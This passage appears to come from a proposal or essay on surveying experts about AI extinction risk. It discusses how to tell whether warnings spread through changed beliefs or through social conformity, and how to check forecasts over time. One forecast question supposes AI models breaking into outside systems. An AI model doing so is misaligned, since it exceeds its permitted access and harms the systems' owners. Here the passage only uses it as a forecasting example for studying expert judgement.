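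If people moved towards the estimates they saw, this would show that colleagues' opinions influence private beliefs even when no one's reputation is at stake. It would not prove a cascade, because people might still give some weight to their own evidence. If private estimates hardly changed during a wave but many more people became willing to sign a warning, the wave would have changed what people were prepared to say more than what they believed.

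Comparing the two random halves would not show what caused a change they shared. Members' reasons would help explain it, especially if they named an incident or argument they had not mentioned before. Repeating the study over several waves would help more, because waves and major incidents would sometimes occur separately.

The organisers should also ask questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether another company will report that its models have broken into outside systems. They could then check whether the answers of people who followed their colleagues became more accurate or only more alike. Good short-term forecasts would give readers some evidence of whose judgement to trust, though they would not prove that someone was right about extinction.
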